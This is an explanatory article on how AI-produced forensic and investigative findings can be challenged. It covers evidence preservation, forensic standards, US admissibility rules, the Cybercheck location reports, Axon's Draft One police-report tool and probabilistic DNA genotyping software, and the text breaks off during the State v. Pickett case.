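# How AI-produced investigative findings can be challenged in security, audit and court

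## What a second party needs in order to challenge a finding

An investigative finding is a conclusion about facts, such as where someone was, what a device contains or whether a program has a security flaw. AI systems now produce many such findings. They place suspects at crime scenes, examine seized phones and laptops, report software flaws and draft audit work. Some of these findings are wrong, and someone other than the producer usually has a reason to check them. This second party may be a defendant, an opposing expert, the maintainer of the software, an audit inspector or a court. A finding's contestability is the degree to which a second party can test it and have it changed if it is wrong.

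In an invented case, a company in New York suspects a leak and runs an AI agent on an employee's work laptop. The agent, a language model that chooses and runs software tools over several steps, reports that the employee copied a confidential price list to a USB stick at 02:14 on 14 January. The employee says she was asleep, and she hires a forensic expert to dispute the report. The expert would need five things.

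1. Notice of the finding. The employee has to know what the agent reported, and that an agent reported it. If her dismissal letter mentions only "a breach of policy", the expert has nothing to dispute.
2. Preserved evidence. The expert needs the laptop's data as they stood when the agent read them. If the IT department has wiped the machine and given it to a new hire, nobody can test the claim.
3. A record of the steps. Computers often store times in UTC, the world's reference time, and 02:14 UTC on 14 January is 21:14 on 13 January in New York. Did the agent convert it? A tool log, which stores each command the agent ran and what the command returned, could settle that in minutes.
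4. The means to repeat the work. The expert needs the same tools in the same versions and settings, and enough time and money to run them.
5. A forum that can change the result. Somebody with the power to withdraw the finding has to hear the expert out.

These conditions can partly substitute for one another, except for the forum, which nothing can replace. If the expert has the laptop's data but no tool log, she can analyze the data herself and reach her own answer, though she may never learn where the agent went wrong. With the log but no data, she can spot a bad inference but has to take the company's word for what was on the drive.

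*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) arrives at a similar list by cataloguing how challenges to algorithmic decisions fail. Some people get no reason for the decision, or get a reason but no evidence to check it against. Others have evidence but nowhere to take it, face reviewers with no fixed standards, or win and see nothing corrected. Stewart also coded 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved cases, challengers won 1 of 11 when they had no access to evidence about the system and 101 of 109 when they had at least some.

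That enormous gap probably overstates the effect of access. One researcher did all the coding, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still running. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access whenever the plaintiffs could state a specific, testable claim about the system, so some cases may have been coded as having access because they were already strong. Stewart claims only an association and expects selection effects to explain much of it. In six cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access to evidence but still lost, because American law shields platforms from that kind of liability.

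### Contestability, accuracy, explanation and audit

Legal scholars developed the idea of contestability for decisions, such as loan refusals, before anyone applied it to forensic findings. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued in *The Right to Contest AI* that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process (the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure). American proposals at the time relied mainly on system-wide measures such as impact assessments, while European Union law already gave people a right to contest some automated decisions.

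Kaminski and Urban classify schemes for contesting decisions by two choices legislators make. The first is whether to fix the details in advance, including the deadline for a reply, or set a general standard for others to interpret. The second is whether to grant only a procedure or also rights to a particular result. The second choice matters a good deal to the employee. If she has only a right to a procedure, an appeal panel may have to listen to her but need not withdraw a finding she has disproved. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) include this concern in their definition, which requires the ability to "effectively challenge" a decision.

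Whether a finding can be challenged is a separate question from whether it is accurate. If the employee did copy the file at 02:14 but the company then wiped the laptop, the finding is correct and nobody can challenge it. If the company had instead kept everything and handed it over, but the agent had misread the time zone, the finding would be wrong but open to challenge. Accuracy figures don't show whether a particular finding can be challenged, because they describe a system's record over many cases. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish showing that a model is reliable overall, which is a job for its developers and users and rests on its track record, from contesting one past decision, where the person affected has to find the error. Even if an agent is right 99 times in 100, the employee still needs to know whether it was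 wrong in her case.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) explains precisely how a single decision can be wrong, using examples such as software that detects cheating in exams. The school wants to fail a student if she cheated (y = 1) and not otherwise (y = 0). It cannot observe y, so it looks at her recorded features x, such as her answers, and accuses her when the probability P(y = 1 | x) exceeds some threshold τ. It does not know that probability either, so it relies on a model's estimate, and the recorded features may contain mistakes. The accusation can therefore be wrong because the estimate or the data are wrong. It can also be wrong when both are correct, because a student with a high probability of having cheated may still be innocent.

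Freiesleben and colleagues derive from this three kinds of evidence that should make a decision maker back down by its own standards. These are a rival model with equally good support that gives the opposite answer for this person, a false entry in the data that changes the outcome when corrected, and a neglected fact that overrules the prediction. In the laptop case, the equivalents are an equally respected tool that dates the copy differently, a system clock set to the wrong day, and a log showing that a scheduled backup wrote the file while nobody was at the keyboard. The expert needs the preserved data to produce any of them.

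Explanations give a second party limited help in challenging a finding. Counterfactual explanations, a popular kind, describe a change in the input that would have changed the output, for instance that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. Freiesleben and colleagues show that when such a statement clashes with common sense, it reveals that the model errs somewhere around this case, but not that it erred in the case itself. Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about using counterfactuals to catch faulty data or computation. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own altered inputs on the model, which gives them some of the means to repeat the work.

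An audit lets an inspector examine a system or its records, but the inspector may work for the producer, look at thousands of cases together and have no power over any of them. The company's agent could keep perfect logs and pass an audit every year, but this would not help the employee if the company refused to show her the logs.

### Chain of custody and hashing

Of the five conditions, preserved evidence has the most established procedures. The chain of custody is the record of who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. *Grand Theft App* (2021), a study of apps that connect to cars, describes it as complete proof of where the digital traces have been and says it helps identify anyone who tampers with them.

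For the laptop, an investigator would typically take the machine, write down its serial number, the time, the place and her own name, and seal it in a bag. In the laboratory, a technician connects the drive through a write blocker, which lets a computer read the drive but not write to it. The technician then makes an image, which is a bit-for-bit copy and so includes deleted material that is still on the drive. Software computes a hash of the drive and a hash of the image.

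A hash is a fingerprint computed from data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, whether a single word or a whole drive, into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the input makes the output look completely different. If the drive and the image have the same hash, the image is a faithful copy. The technician enters the hash in the custody record, locks the original away and hands out copies for analysis. Whenever a copy changes hands, somebody adds a line to the record. Months later, the employee's expert receives a copy, computes its hash and compares it with the recorded one.

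If the hashes match, the data are bit-for-bit identical to what the technician first hashed. With 2^256 possible values, an accidental match is too unlikely to matter. Deliberate matches are a concern with older functions, because researchers have constructed pairs of different files that share a hash under MD5 and under SHA-1, both of which laboratories have long used.

A match doesn't establish what happened before the first hash was taken. If a colleague borrowed the laptop the previous day, or its clock was wrong, the image preserves the misleading data exactly. The comparison also depends on the custody record. A company that could replace both the image and the recorded hash could produce a match at any time, so the expert would be wise to ask for a copy of the hash on the day of the seizure. Nor does a match show that the data was interpreted correctly. If an agent reads 02:14 UTC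 as 02:14 in New York, the finding is five hours off even though all the hashes match.

### The forensic standards

The *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence* (Williams, 2012), written for British police through the Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO), restates four well-known principles for handling digital evidence. Police should not change data that a court may later rely on. Anyone who has to touch the original data must be competent to do so and able to explain their actions in evidence. Under Principle 3, which bears most directly on a second party, investigators should record every process they apply to the evidence, so that an outsider with no stake in the case can repeat the steps and "achieve the same result". The head of the investigation is responsible for compliance.

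The wording of Principle 3 suits a deterministic tool, one that gives the same output every time for the same input and settings. Language models often don't. *Computer forensics and the ACPO guide*, an article from the Society for Computers and Law, offers a softer version in which the outsider should "where possible" reach the same "or comparable" result. That is sensible for a phone whose contents change whenever it is on. For an AI agent, it would loosen the test considerably, since two reports that differ only in the time of the copy are arguably comparable.

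ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), an international standard for handling digital evidence, has four requirements. Auditability means an independent assessor can evaluate what the handlers did. Justifiability means the handlers can defend the actions and methods they chose. Repeatability means getting the same results in the same testing environment, with the same computer and drive, and reproducibility means getting them in a different environment, with another computer or operator.

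The company could meet the repeatability test and still be wrong, because its agent could make the same mistake on every rerun and return 02:14 ten times in a row on the company's own machine. Using a different tool is a better check, though not a conclusive one. *Towards Increasing Trust In Expert Evidence Derived From Malware Forensic Tools* (2020) objects to the common claim that a second tool "confirms" a result, because both tools may be wrong in the same way. Disagreement between tools is more useful than agreement, because it shows that at least one result needs another look. In the Florida trial of Casey Anthony in 2011, a discrepancy of this kind emerged between two programs that experts had used to read internet history.

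Some examinations cannot be repeated, and *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) concludes that this considerably reduces the value of the evidence. Italian criminal procedure partly makes up for the lost chance to repeat the work by giving the suspect early notice. According to *Mobile Forensics*, when a test concerns something whose state may change, the prosecutor must tell the suspect when and where the test will be assigned, and that she may appoint her own technical consultant.

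ISO/IEC 27037 covers evidence handling only up to preservation and expressly excludes analysis. The agent's time zone mistake occurred in analysis, so the company could follow that standard fully and still publish the wrong time. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27042 (2015), covers analysis and interpretation. Under it, investigators should record enough to allow independent scrutiny.

These texts are old but still in use. ACPO ceased to exist in March 2015, when the National Police Chiefs' Council replaced it, according to the publisher history of ACPO's 2012 guide. A police standards board reviewed the guide in March 2021 and judged it dated but still relevant. Immigration Enforcement, part of the British Home Office, requires its staff to follow the guide whenever they examine a device. BSI, the British standards body, lists its edition of the ISO text, *BS EN ISO/IEC 27037:2016*, as current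 and under review.

England and Wales also have a binding code, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), whose second version came into force on 2 October 2025. It requires forensic units to run a quality system with valid methods. It applies to capturing, processing and analysing data from storage devices, but not yet to analysing network traffic. It covers only work for the criminal justice system, so an employee in a dispute with a private company could not rely on it.

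### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

In an American court, a judge decides whether a jury may hear expert evidence, sometimes after a separate admissibility hearing. The oldest test still in use, which applies in New York and some other states, is whether the expert's method has gained general acceptance in its field. It comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case in which a federal appeals court refused to admit an early lie-detector result because the method had not gained that acceptance.

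In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court gave federal judges a list of questions for deciding whether to admit expert scientific testimony: whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has gone through peer review, how often it errs, whether any standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it. The judge weighs the answers together, and no single one is decisive.

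AI tools can do badly on this list. *86% fake* (Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon, 2026) gives the example of a proprietary program that gives a video an 86 per cent chance of being a deepfake and keeps no audit trail. File compression might have produced the same score, and an expert who cannot see the program's steps has trouble ruling that out. The difficulty extends beyond new AI products. According to *Process-Driven Modelling of Media Forensic Investigations*, only very specific methods in media forensics meet the Daubert criteria well enough.

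Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's testimony must help the court, rest on sufficient facts and use reliable methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. When testimony fell short of these requirements, some judges had been leaving the shortfall for the jury to weigh. An amendment in December 2023 made explicit that the side offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement.

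Suppose the company sues the employee in federal court and calls a security expert to present what the agent found. The employee's lawyer can ask how often the agent misdates a file. The expert can't give a figure unless someone has run a validation study, which is a test on cases with known answers. A low error rate would help the company, but it would describe the method in general. The time-zone mistake is a fault in how the agent applied the method to this laptop, and the employee's side needs the tool log to prove it.

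Rule 702 governs witness testimony. If the company offers the agent's report without an expert to testify to it, the rule may not apply, and a proposed federal Rule 707 would fill that gap. If the company dismisses her and she never gets to court, no judge applies these tests, and she can appeal only through whatever procedure the company has.

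## Cybercheck and Draft One: police tools that did not keep their records

For several years, police departments across the United States bought location reports from Cybercheck, a system sold by Global Intelligence, a small Canadian company. An officer entered basic case details in an online portal, and the system returned a report that placed a suspect at a particular place and time, often years in the past. Adam Mosher, the company's founder, testified that no human was involved between the officer's entry and the finished report. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) puts the price at as little as $309 a case.

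*State v. Black* (2024), an Ohio Court of Appeals decision, summarizes how Mosher explained the method to a jury in Akron, Ohio. Cybercheck builds a "cyber profile" of the suspect from email addresses, social media accounts and similar identifiers. Apps on a phone constantly look for open wireless networks and try to connect to them, and each network has a physical location. If the system can tie an attempted connection to the profile, it can estimate where the person was. At another trial, Mosher said the method was accurate to about 25 meters, according to the same court's *State v. Mahdi* (2023). He also said that all the information came from open sources, meaning public information that police can gather without a warrant.

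A finding like this depends on several conclusions, any of which can be wrong even if the others are right. The email address must belong to the suspect, the suspect's phone must have tried to reach that network at that time, and the router or printer must have been where the system placed it. Mosher testified in several jurisdictions that Cybercheck keeps no record of where it got its data, how it connected one item to another or how it calculated the accuracy score on each report. It keeps only the data it classifies as relevant, which go into the report. Contrary information, such as signs that an email address belongs to somebody else, affects the score but is not kept, even though a defendant would want it most.

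At a Texas hearing in January 2024, Mosher said the company could not keep everything it crawled because "it's zettabytes of data". A zettabyte is a million petabytes. A 2024 NBC News investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reported that in one Akron case the software searched for 21 days and went through 1.1 petabytes. Mosher had testified in November 2022 that agencies had run about 24,000 searches. If every search had been that large, the total would be roughly 26,000 petabytes, or less than 3 percent of a zettabyte.

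That is still far more than a small company could sensibly store. But to test a finding, a defense expert needs only the few records the report relies on and any evidence against the finding, which would take up very little space. Mosher has also given a different reason, telling an Ohio court that Cybercheck processes data but does not collect it, and mentioning "other considerations around governance and compliance".

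### The Mendoza reports

On the night of 2 August 2020, gunmen in Akron shot at a family getting out of a car and killed a 20-month-old boy, Tyree Halsell. Detectives suspected Phillip Mendoza. They obtained his phone's location data from Sprint and served a warrant on Google for devices near the scene, but neither search placed him there. The case stalled for two years. Then Cybercheck produced a three-page report. According to it, Mendoza's "cyber profile" had pinged two wireless devices near 1228 Fifth Avenue, where the shooting happened, shortly after 9 pm. The report listed the accuracy as 93.13 percent.

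Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the report put Mendoza at the scene on 20 August, 18 days after the murder. A police employee had apparently typed that date instead of 2 August. A second report later appeared with the right date. Everything else was the same, including the network devices, the time of day, the length of the stay and the 93.13 percent figure.

Global Intelligence stands by both reports. An employee, whom the company would not name, told Wired that it is "not uncommon" for the same profile and device to turn up at a location on another date. Mendoza could have gone to the same address on both evenings, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for every other detail to match as well. There are more ordinary explanations. The software may not have used the date it was given, or somebody may have corrected the date on the first report by hand and never run a second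 search. The system may also have attributed a stranger's email address to Mendoza, in which case both reports could describe the movements of a real phone that was never his.

A few ordinary records would distinguish these explanations. Two real visits would leave two sets of connection records with different dates, and the times of day would probably differ by at least a few seconds. If the software ignored the date, both reports would be based on the same records. A tool log would show whether anyone had run a second search, and the source for the email address would show whose it was. Cybercheck had kept none of this, so neither Malarcik nor the prosecutors nor a judge could determine whether any step had failed, or which one.

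Although the first report was plainly suspect, it still matters which step failed, because the second report has the correct date and no visible mistake. If the only fault was a typing error at the police station, the second report might be sound. If the software ignores dates, the second report is as worthless as the first, and so are Cybercheck's reports in every other case that depends on when someone was at a particular place. A defendant who has only the final output can sometimes show that it conflicts with something else, but he cannot show how far the fault extends, and the company can go on treating each error as a one-off.

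Access to the program's code might have shown, for example, whether the search used the date, but it could not have shown whose email address it was. Malarcik asked for the software in another case, subpoenaed Mosher and hired a forensics expert. He says the code that experts eventually saw, in a separate case, was a couple of hundred lines for searching public websites. Mosher had testified that the software had a million lines of code and more than 700 algorithms. Neither he nor the company answered Wired's questions about this.

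Malarcik then asked for a Daubert hearing. Two days before the hearing, the prosecutors decided not to use Cybercheck, and they later withdrew its reports in three other cases involving four men accused of murder. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and received a sentence of at least 15 years. His plea may well mean that he was on Fifth Avenue that night, but it is not evidence that Cybercheck had detected him there.

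### Could a skilled investigator repeat the work?

Mosher's general answer to complaints about missing records is that the sources are public, so a skilled investigator who is given the report will "come up with the exact same results". He is offering a way to repeat the work in place of preserved evidence and a record of the steps.

The Texas hearing tested that offer. Sheriff's deputies in Midland County were investigating the murder of a woman whose burned body was found in a field. Her former boyfriend, Sergio Cerna, had sent her threatening messages. Cybercheck's report placed him near the scene, with a stated accuracy of 97.25 percent, by linking his profile to a wireless LaserJet printer nearby. No other evidence placed him there, and by the hearing nobody could find the printer. The prosecutor, Lisa Borden, gave up on the report halfway through the hearing, before the defense had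 cross-examined Mosher. "We would have needed to be able to authenticate that data," she told Wired. A jury convicted Cerna without the report, and he received a life sentence.

Public data change, and devices get unplugged and thrown away. An investigator in 2024 cannot search the internet as it stood in 2021 unless somebody saved it. This would be a problem for Mosher's argument even if all of Cybercheck's sources had been public.

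The data probably weren't open source. At Wired's request, Rob Lee, an expert on open-source investigation at the SANS Institute, a security training company, reviewed Cybercheck reports with a team of researchers. Lee says an analyst can learn that a certain phone tried to join a certain network only by intercepting the signal or getting logs from the phone or the network. Neither method is open source, and police would need a warrant. Mosher's résumé lists more than a dozen SANS courses, so if anyone with the right training could get these data, Lee would probably know.

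Other attempts to trace Cybercheck's sources also failed. In the Akron case with the 21-day search, the report tied the defendants, Deshawn Coleman and Eric Farrey Jr., to the Wi-Fi connection of a security camera. Mosher put the accuracy of the report's conclusions at 98.2 percent. According to the defense lawyers' filing, forensic experts could not find the social media accounts that the report cited or determine how the software had verified an email address that it assigned to both men.

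Global Intelligence says that industry analysts replicate its findings by hand, and that cases go forward only on evidence that police have verified for themselves. It didn't explain how anyone could find Wi-Fi connection records in public sources. Its claim about manual replication is also hard to reconcile with Mosher's statement, reported by NBC News, that Cybercheck does work that would take people hundreds of hours. Few defendants could pay for that many hours of work, even if the findings could be replicated.

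At the trial of Adarus Black in November 2022, Mosher also testified that Cybercheck had run about 2,900 location searches since January 2021 and that the person had been somewhere else only once. If a score of 93 to 98 percent means the chance that the location is right, 2,900 searches should have produced somewhere between 50 and 200 misses. Either the scores mean something else, or the count of misses is far too low. A validation study on people whose whereabouts were known could have settled the question. Mosher said at one hearing that Cybercheck had never been peer reviewed, and at a later one that the University of Saskatchewan had reviewed it. As proof, he produced a 47-page document that looked like a manual, and the university said it had taken no part in creating it.

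Several police customers also reported results that were wrong or could not be confirmed. An official at Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation wrote to the company that an email provider had responded to a search warrant by saying that an email address in a Cybercheck report "doesn't exist and has never existed". Detectives in Aurora, Colorado, visited a house where Cybercheck had located a router, but the resident had lived there for more than 20 years and had never owned a router by that name. An analyst in Mississippi wrote that the suspects Cybercheck gave her in a missing-child case were "completely false".

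In these cases an outside source could contradict one concrete item in the report. When no such source exists, the finding simply stands.

Some Cybercheck reports did help police, or could have. Aurora's police department called two of its five reports beneficial, although neither had led to an arrest. The chief counsel to the prosecutor in Summit County, which includes Akron, said that in the cases that went to trial, some of Cybercheck's findings matched what detectives had found on foot. In South Elgin, Illinois, a report the police had paid for placed an abducted girl, Kayla Unbehaun, and her mother in Oregon. That was apparently correct, since investigators learned after the girl was found in 2023 that the two had lived there until several months earlier. But the sergeant on the case couldn't use the report to get a search warrant, because Cybercheck supplied nothing to support it.

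### What the courts decided

No Ohio appeals court has ruled on whether Cybercheck works. Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black, both convicted of murder by juries that had heard Mosher testify, lost their appeals. Neither man's lawyers had asked for a Daubert hearing at trial, and that mattered more in the appeals than anything about the software.

A defendant who doesn't object at trial can still appeal for "plain error", but must show that the error changed the outcome. In *Black* the judges assumed "without deciding" that Mosher's testimony was improper and asked whether the rest of the evidence would have been enough. Witnesses had seen Black leave a party with the driver of the car used in the shooting and come back with him afterwards. Black was then on the run for 19 months, and he was armed and carrying a false identity card when police caught him. The court upheld the conviction.

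Mahdi also argued that his lawyer had been ineffective in not requesting a hearing. The court found no reasonable probability of a different verdict. The wounded survivor had picked Mahdi out of a set of photographs, and a shell casing at the scene carried DNA that matched his mother's. According to the opinion, the murder took place just before 6:50 pm. A detective who mapped Mahdi's ordinary phone records testified that they put the phone near the barbershop at 5:30 and in a different area at 7:13. Mosher's Cybercheck evidence put it close to the shop between 6:30 and 6:45. The conviction may be right, but the most precise claim the jury heard about Mahdi's location came from a system whose workings nobody had tested.

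When defense lawyers objected, trial judges were much less willing to accept the evidence. In 2023 a New York judge excluded Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that the tool was reliable or well accepted. Judges in Akron ruled that the evidence could not be used against several defendants unless the defense got access to the software, which Mosher refused to hand over, saying it was proprietary. Prosecutors appealed and won twice in September 2024.

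In *State v. Carr* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2024), brothers Demonte and Demetrius Carr were accused of killing a man the day after he murdered their brother. Demonte's lawyers asked the prosecution for Cybercheck's data, sources and algorithms in June 2023, but didn't raise the request with the judge until September, two weeks before trial. Mosher told the court that in another case he had offered to spend days showing the defense's experts the system, but that he would not "blindly send" the material, even under a protective order. The judge gave prosecutors 48 hours to produce the material and then excluded the Cybercheck evidence.

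The appeals court reversed. Ohio's rules require a judge to choose the mildest sanction that will serve the purpose, and the trial judge had not considered postponing the trial, letting the defense subpoena Mosher, or holding a Daubert hearing. The defense had not asked for a subpoena or a hearing.

The court left open whether Cybercheck's data and algorithms are "reasonably available" to prosecutors, a question that may matter more in the long run. Prosecutors must disclose what they have and what is reasonably available to them, and they said the software was neither. The judges remarked that Cybercheck sells only to law enforcement and exists to help the state investigate crimes. They wrote that if it acts as an arm of the state, there is an argument that its data and algorithms count as reasonably available. A ruling to that effect would stop police from avoiding disclosure by buying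 findings from a private company, but it would not recover data that the company had already discarded.

A week later, in *State of Ohio v. Javion D. Rankin* (2024), the same court reversed a second exclusion. The trial judge had tried to replicate the Cybercheck report with Google searches, more or less what Mosher said any skilled person could do, and had put images of the results in the order. The appeals court held that judges may not conduct their own investigations and sent the case back for a decision under the proper rule.

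Mosher's credibility also came under attack. He told a court in Boulder, Colorado, that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases. Canadian prosecutors wrote that in one case the defendant had pleaded guilty on the first day and Mosher had never testified, and that in the other nobody had been charged. Boulder prosecutors moved to dismiss their case in August 2023, without giving a reason in the filing. A Summit County prosecutor attributed the discrepancy to something "lost in translation", and the company used the same phrase. In 2024 the county sheriff's office confirmed that it was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath.

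The longest-running case ended in March 2026. New York State Police had arrested Edward Holley in 2023 for the 2003 murder of his former girlfriend, Megan McDonald, and their criminal complaint cited Cybercheck. For *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police*, Gomez (2024) obtained messages between an investigator and Mosher showing that both knew local prosecutors had doubts about the evidence. *Retrial begins in long-delayed Megan McDonald murder case* (Gomez, 2026) reports that the police went ahead without consulting the district attorney, whose office had earlier declined to prosecute.

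Holley's first trial ended in April 2025 with a hung jury. The second jury deliberated for 13 days and acquitted him, and jurors told Nandy (2026), in *Not guilty verdict*, that the prosecution's case had "a lot of holes". According to Gomez (2026), in *Edward Holley speaks out after acquittal in Megan McDonald murder retrial*, the Cybercheck evidence never got into court because it was by then considered unreliable. Although this evidence was kept out, Holley had been in jail since his indictment in January 2024. The police had other reasons to suspect him, including statements that prosecutors called conflicting, so nobody can say how much Cybercheck contributed to the arrest. The rules of evidence govern what a jury hears, so they gave him no way to contest the report before the police acted on it.

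### Draft One and the missing draft

With Draft One, most of the evidence survives and only one document is missing. Axon, which makes the Taser and many police body cameras, launched the product in 2024. Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft police report with gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer edits the draft, adds whatever the microphone missed and signs the report.

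*Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that the system did not keep the model's draft. Once an officer had pasted the text into the department's records system and closed the browser tab, the original was gone. Only the edited report remained, with nothing to mark which sentences came from the model. The foundation quoted an Axon product manager who said this was by design, because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors, from whom defense lawyers could otherwise request the draft.

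A better argument for Axon's choice is that police officers have always revised their reports, and few people expect them to save every version of a typed document. The recording still exists, and anyone who doubts the report can listen to it. The officer also signs the final text and so takes responsibility for every word, even those the officer didn't write.

This works for events that the camera captured clearly, but reports often matter most where the recording is ambiguous or doesn't show what happened. For example, a report on a traffic stop might state that the driver "reached under the seat" when the camera was pointing at the door and the driver denies it. If the officer added that sentence from memory, a lawyer can question him about the light, his angle of view and how well he remembers it. If the model generated it from the audio, a second officer may have shouted something about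 the seat, or the model may have misheard or invented the line and the first officer failed to correct it. By the time of the trial, the first officer may sincerely remember seeing it because he has read it several times in his own report.

Comparing the software's draft with the final report would quickly show who wrote each sentence. Without the draft, the defense has to rely on the officer's recollection. He can adopt a disputed sentence as his own observation, or blame the software if the sentence turns out to be false. An officer who types a report from scratch can't blame the software. His earlier versions might be interesting, but they aren't needed to establish who wrote the report.

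Running the same recording through Draft One again would not recover the lost draft. A language model can word a report differently each time, and Axon may have changed the model or its instructions since. If the sentence about the seat appears in a new draft, that is some evidence that the model wrote it the first time, but the defense learns very little if it doesn't appear.

### Two laws on record-keeping

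California's Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, requires police to disclose on a report that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any video and audio recordings used for the report. A California department therefore cannot lawfully use Draft One in the form that the Electronic Frontier Foundation described.

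In the traffic stop, the driver's lawyer could now ask for the first draft and look for the sentence about the seat. The law also says that a draft does not count as the officer's statement, so an officer doesn't have to answer for words he deleted. It doesn't expressly require departments to keep the transcript or record the model version, so a lawyer might establish that the model wrote the sentence and still not learn why. Because the law is about police reports, it doesn't cover a location finding that a detective buys from an outside company and describes in his own words.

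The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2025), known as bill A7172, names Cybercheck in its first sentence and cites its use in nearly 8,000 cases. The opening section states that the act will prohibit AI outputs as evidence but let police use them to generate leads. This would be a drastic response to missing records. It would have kept Mosher from testifying to the juries that convicted Mahdi and Black, but it would not have prevented Holley's arrest.

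But the part of the bill that would change the law contains no such prohibition. It requires a state agency to write a protocol for police departments that use AI. Departments would have to keep records of the system's outputs and "the parameters used by the AI system", and an independent body could audit those records. Facial recognition technology (FRT) systems would also be audited regularly, and police would have to disclose the results "in any case where FRT evidence is used". That requirement assumes such evidence can be used, although the act is meant to ban it, so a judge would have some trouble applying it.

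The record-keeping duty is also narrower than it looks. If "parameters" covers the search terms an officer types in, Akron's police would have had to record the date they entered for Mendoza, and the typing error would have been easy to confirm. The outputs they would have had to keep are the two reports, which Malarcik already had. The police never had the connection records or the source of the email address, and the bill places no duty on the company that discarded them.

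## DNA mixture software: source code, validation and rival results

With Cybercheck, the missing search records were a bigger obstacle than the withheld code. Laboratories that use software to interpret mixed DNA samples, by contrast, keep their measurements, so a second laboratory or a rival program can analyze them again. Defendants have had much more trouble getting the software's source code, the human-readable instructions that make up the program.

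Crime laboratories tell people apart by comparing about 20 places on the genome, called loci, where the length of a repeated stretch of DNA varies. Everybody has two versions, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. An instrument draws a peak for each allele it detects, and more DNA gives a taller peak. If a clean sample comes from one person, an analyst can compare its peaks with a suspect's by eye. A swab from a gun that three people have handled is much harder to interpret, because their peaks overlap, faint alleles fail to appear (drop-out), and stray fragments of DNA add extra peaks (drop-in).

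Probabilistic genotyping is the use of software to weigh whether a particular person contributed to such a sample. The two most common programs in the United States are TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, from the New Zealand research institute ESR. Both report a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | the person contributed) / P(E | the person did not contribute)

Here E is the evidence, meaning the peaks. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the person contributed, and a ratio below 1 supports the claim that he didn't.

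In a simplified example, suppose a faint trace from one person shows only allele 12 at some locus, and the suspect has a 12 and a 14. If he left the trace, his 14 must have dropped out, and the software estimates the chance of that at 20 percent. Suppose also that 4 percent of people have two copies of allele 12 and would always produce this result, while 32 percent have one copy and would produce it only if their other allele dropped out. The probability of this result if somebody else left the trace is then 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.20 = 0.104. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.104, or about 1.9, which is weak support for the claim that the suspect left the trace.

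If another program puts the chance of drop-out at 2 percent, the ratio becomes 0.02 / (0.04 + 0.32 × 0.02), or about 0.43, so the same peak counts against the claim. Programs multiply the ratios from all the loci. If 20 loci looked like this one, the first program would report nearly 500,000 and the second about 1 in 20 million, even though neither contained a bug.

A large ratio is also easy to misread. New York City's crime laboratory called any ratio above 1,000 "very strong" support, according to *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019). But if 10,000 people could equally have left a trace, a ratio of 1,000 raises the suspect's chance of being the source from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 in 11.

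### Why repeated runs differ

A real mixture has too many possible combinations of alleles and DNA amounts for a computer to try them all, so STRmix samples them at random using a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts with one possible explanation of the mixture, predicts the peaks it would produce and compares them with the observed peaks. It then makes a small random change and keeps the new explanation if it fits better. If the new explanation fits worse, the program usually returns to the previous one but sometimes keeps the change, which stops the search from getting stuck on a mediocre answer. After many thousands of steps, the share of steps spent on each combination of alleles becomes its weight, which is used to calculate the likelihood ratio.

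Since the changes are random, two runs on the same data usually give slightly different ratios. A computer's random numbers follow from a starting number called the seed, so a laboratory that records the seed, the software version and the settings can in principle repeat a run exactly. It can also run the analysis several times with different seeds and measure the spread. According to 2013 slides from Cybergenetics, Virginia's state laboratory checked its TrueAllele runs partly by testing whether the match statistics agreed within two log units, a factor of 100. That difference is large for a ratio of 500 but hardly matters for one in the billions.

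An early fault in STRmix shows how identical results from repeated runs can mislead. According to STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, the program calculated its random-number seed by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and 1 am the hour is zero, so every run that started then used the same seed. An analyst who repeated a run during that hour to see how much the result varied would have got the same number twice and might have concluded that it didn't vary.

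### State v. Pickett

On 16 April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's escape route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask but could not interpret the faint samples from the guns. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose software identified him as a source of the DNA on the revolver.

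Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and wrote TrueAllele, testified for two days at a Frye hearing. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code, about 170,000 lines. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert inspect it under supervision on a computer the company supplied. The expert could take notes only by hand and could not run the code, and any breach would trigger an automatic $1 million liability. Perlin estimated that reading all the code would take a person eight and a half years. The trial judge refused to order any further access.

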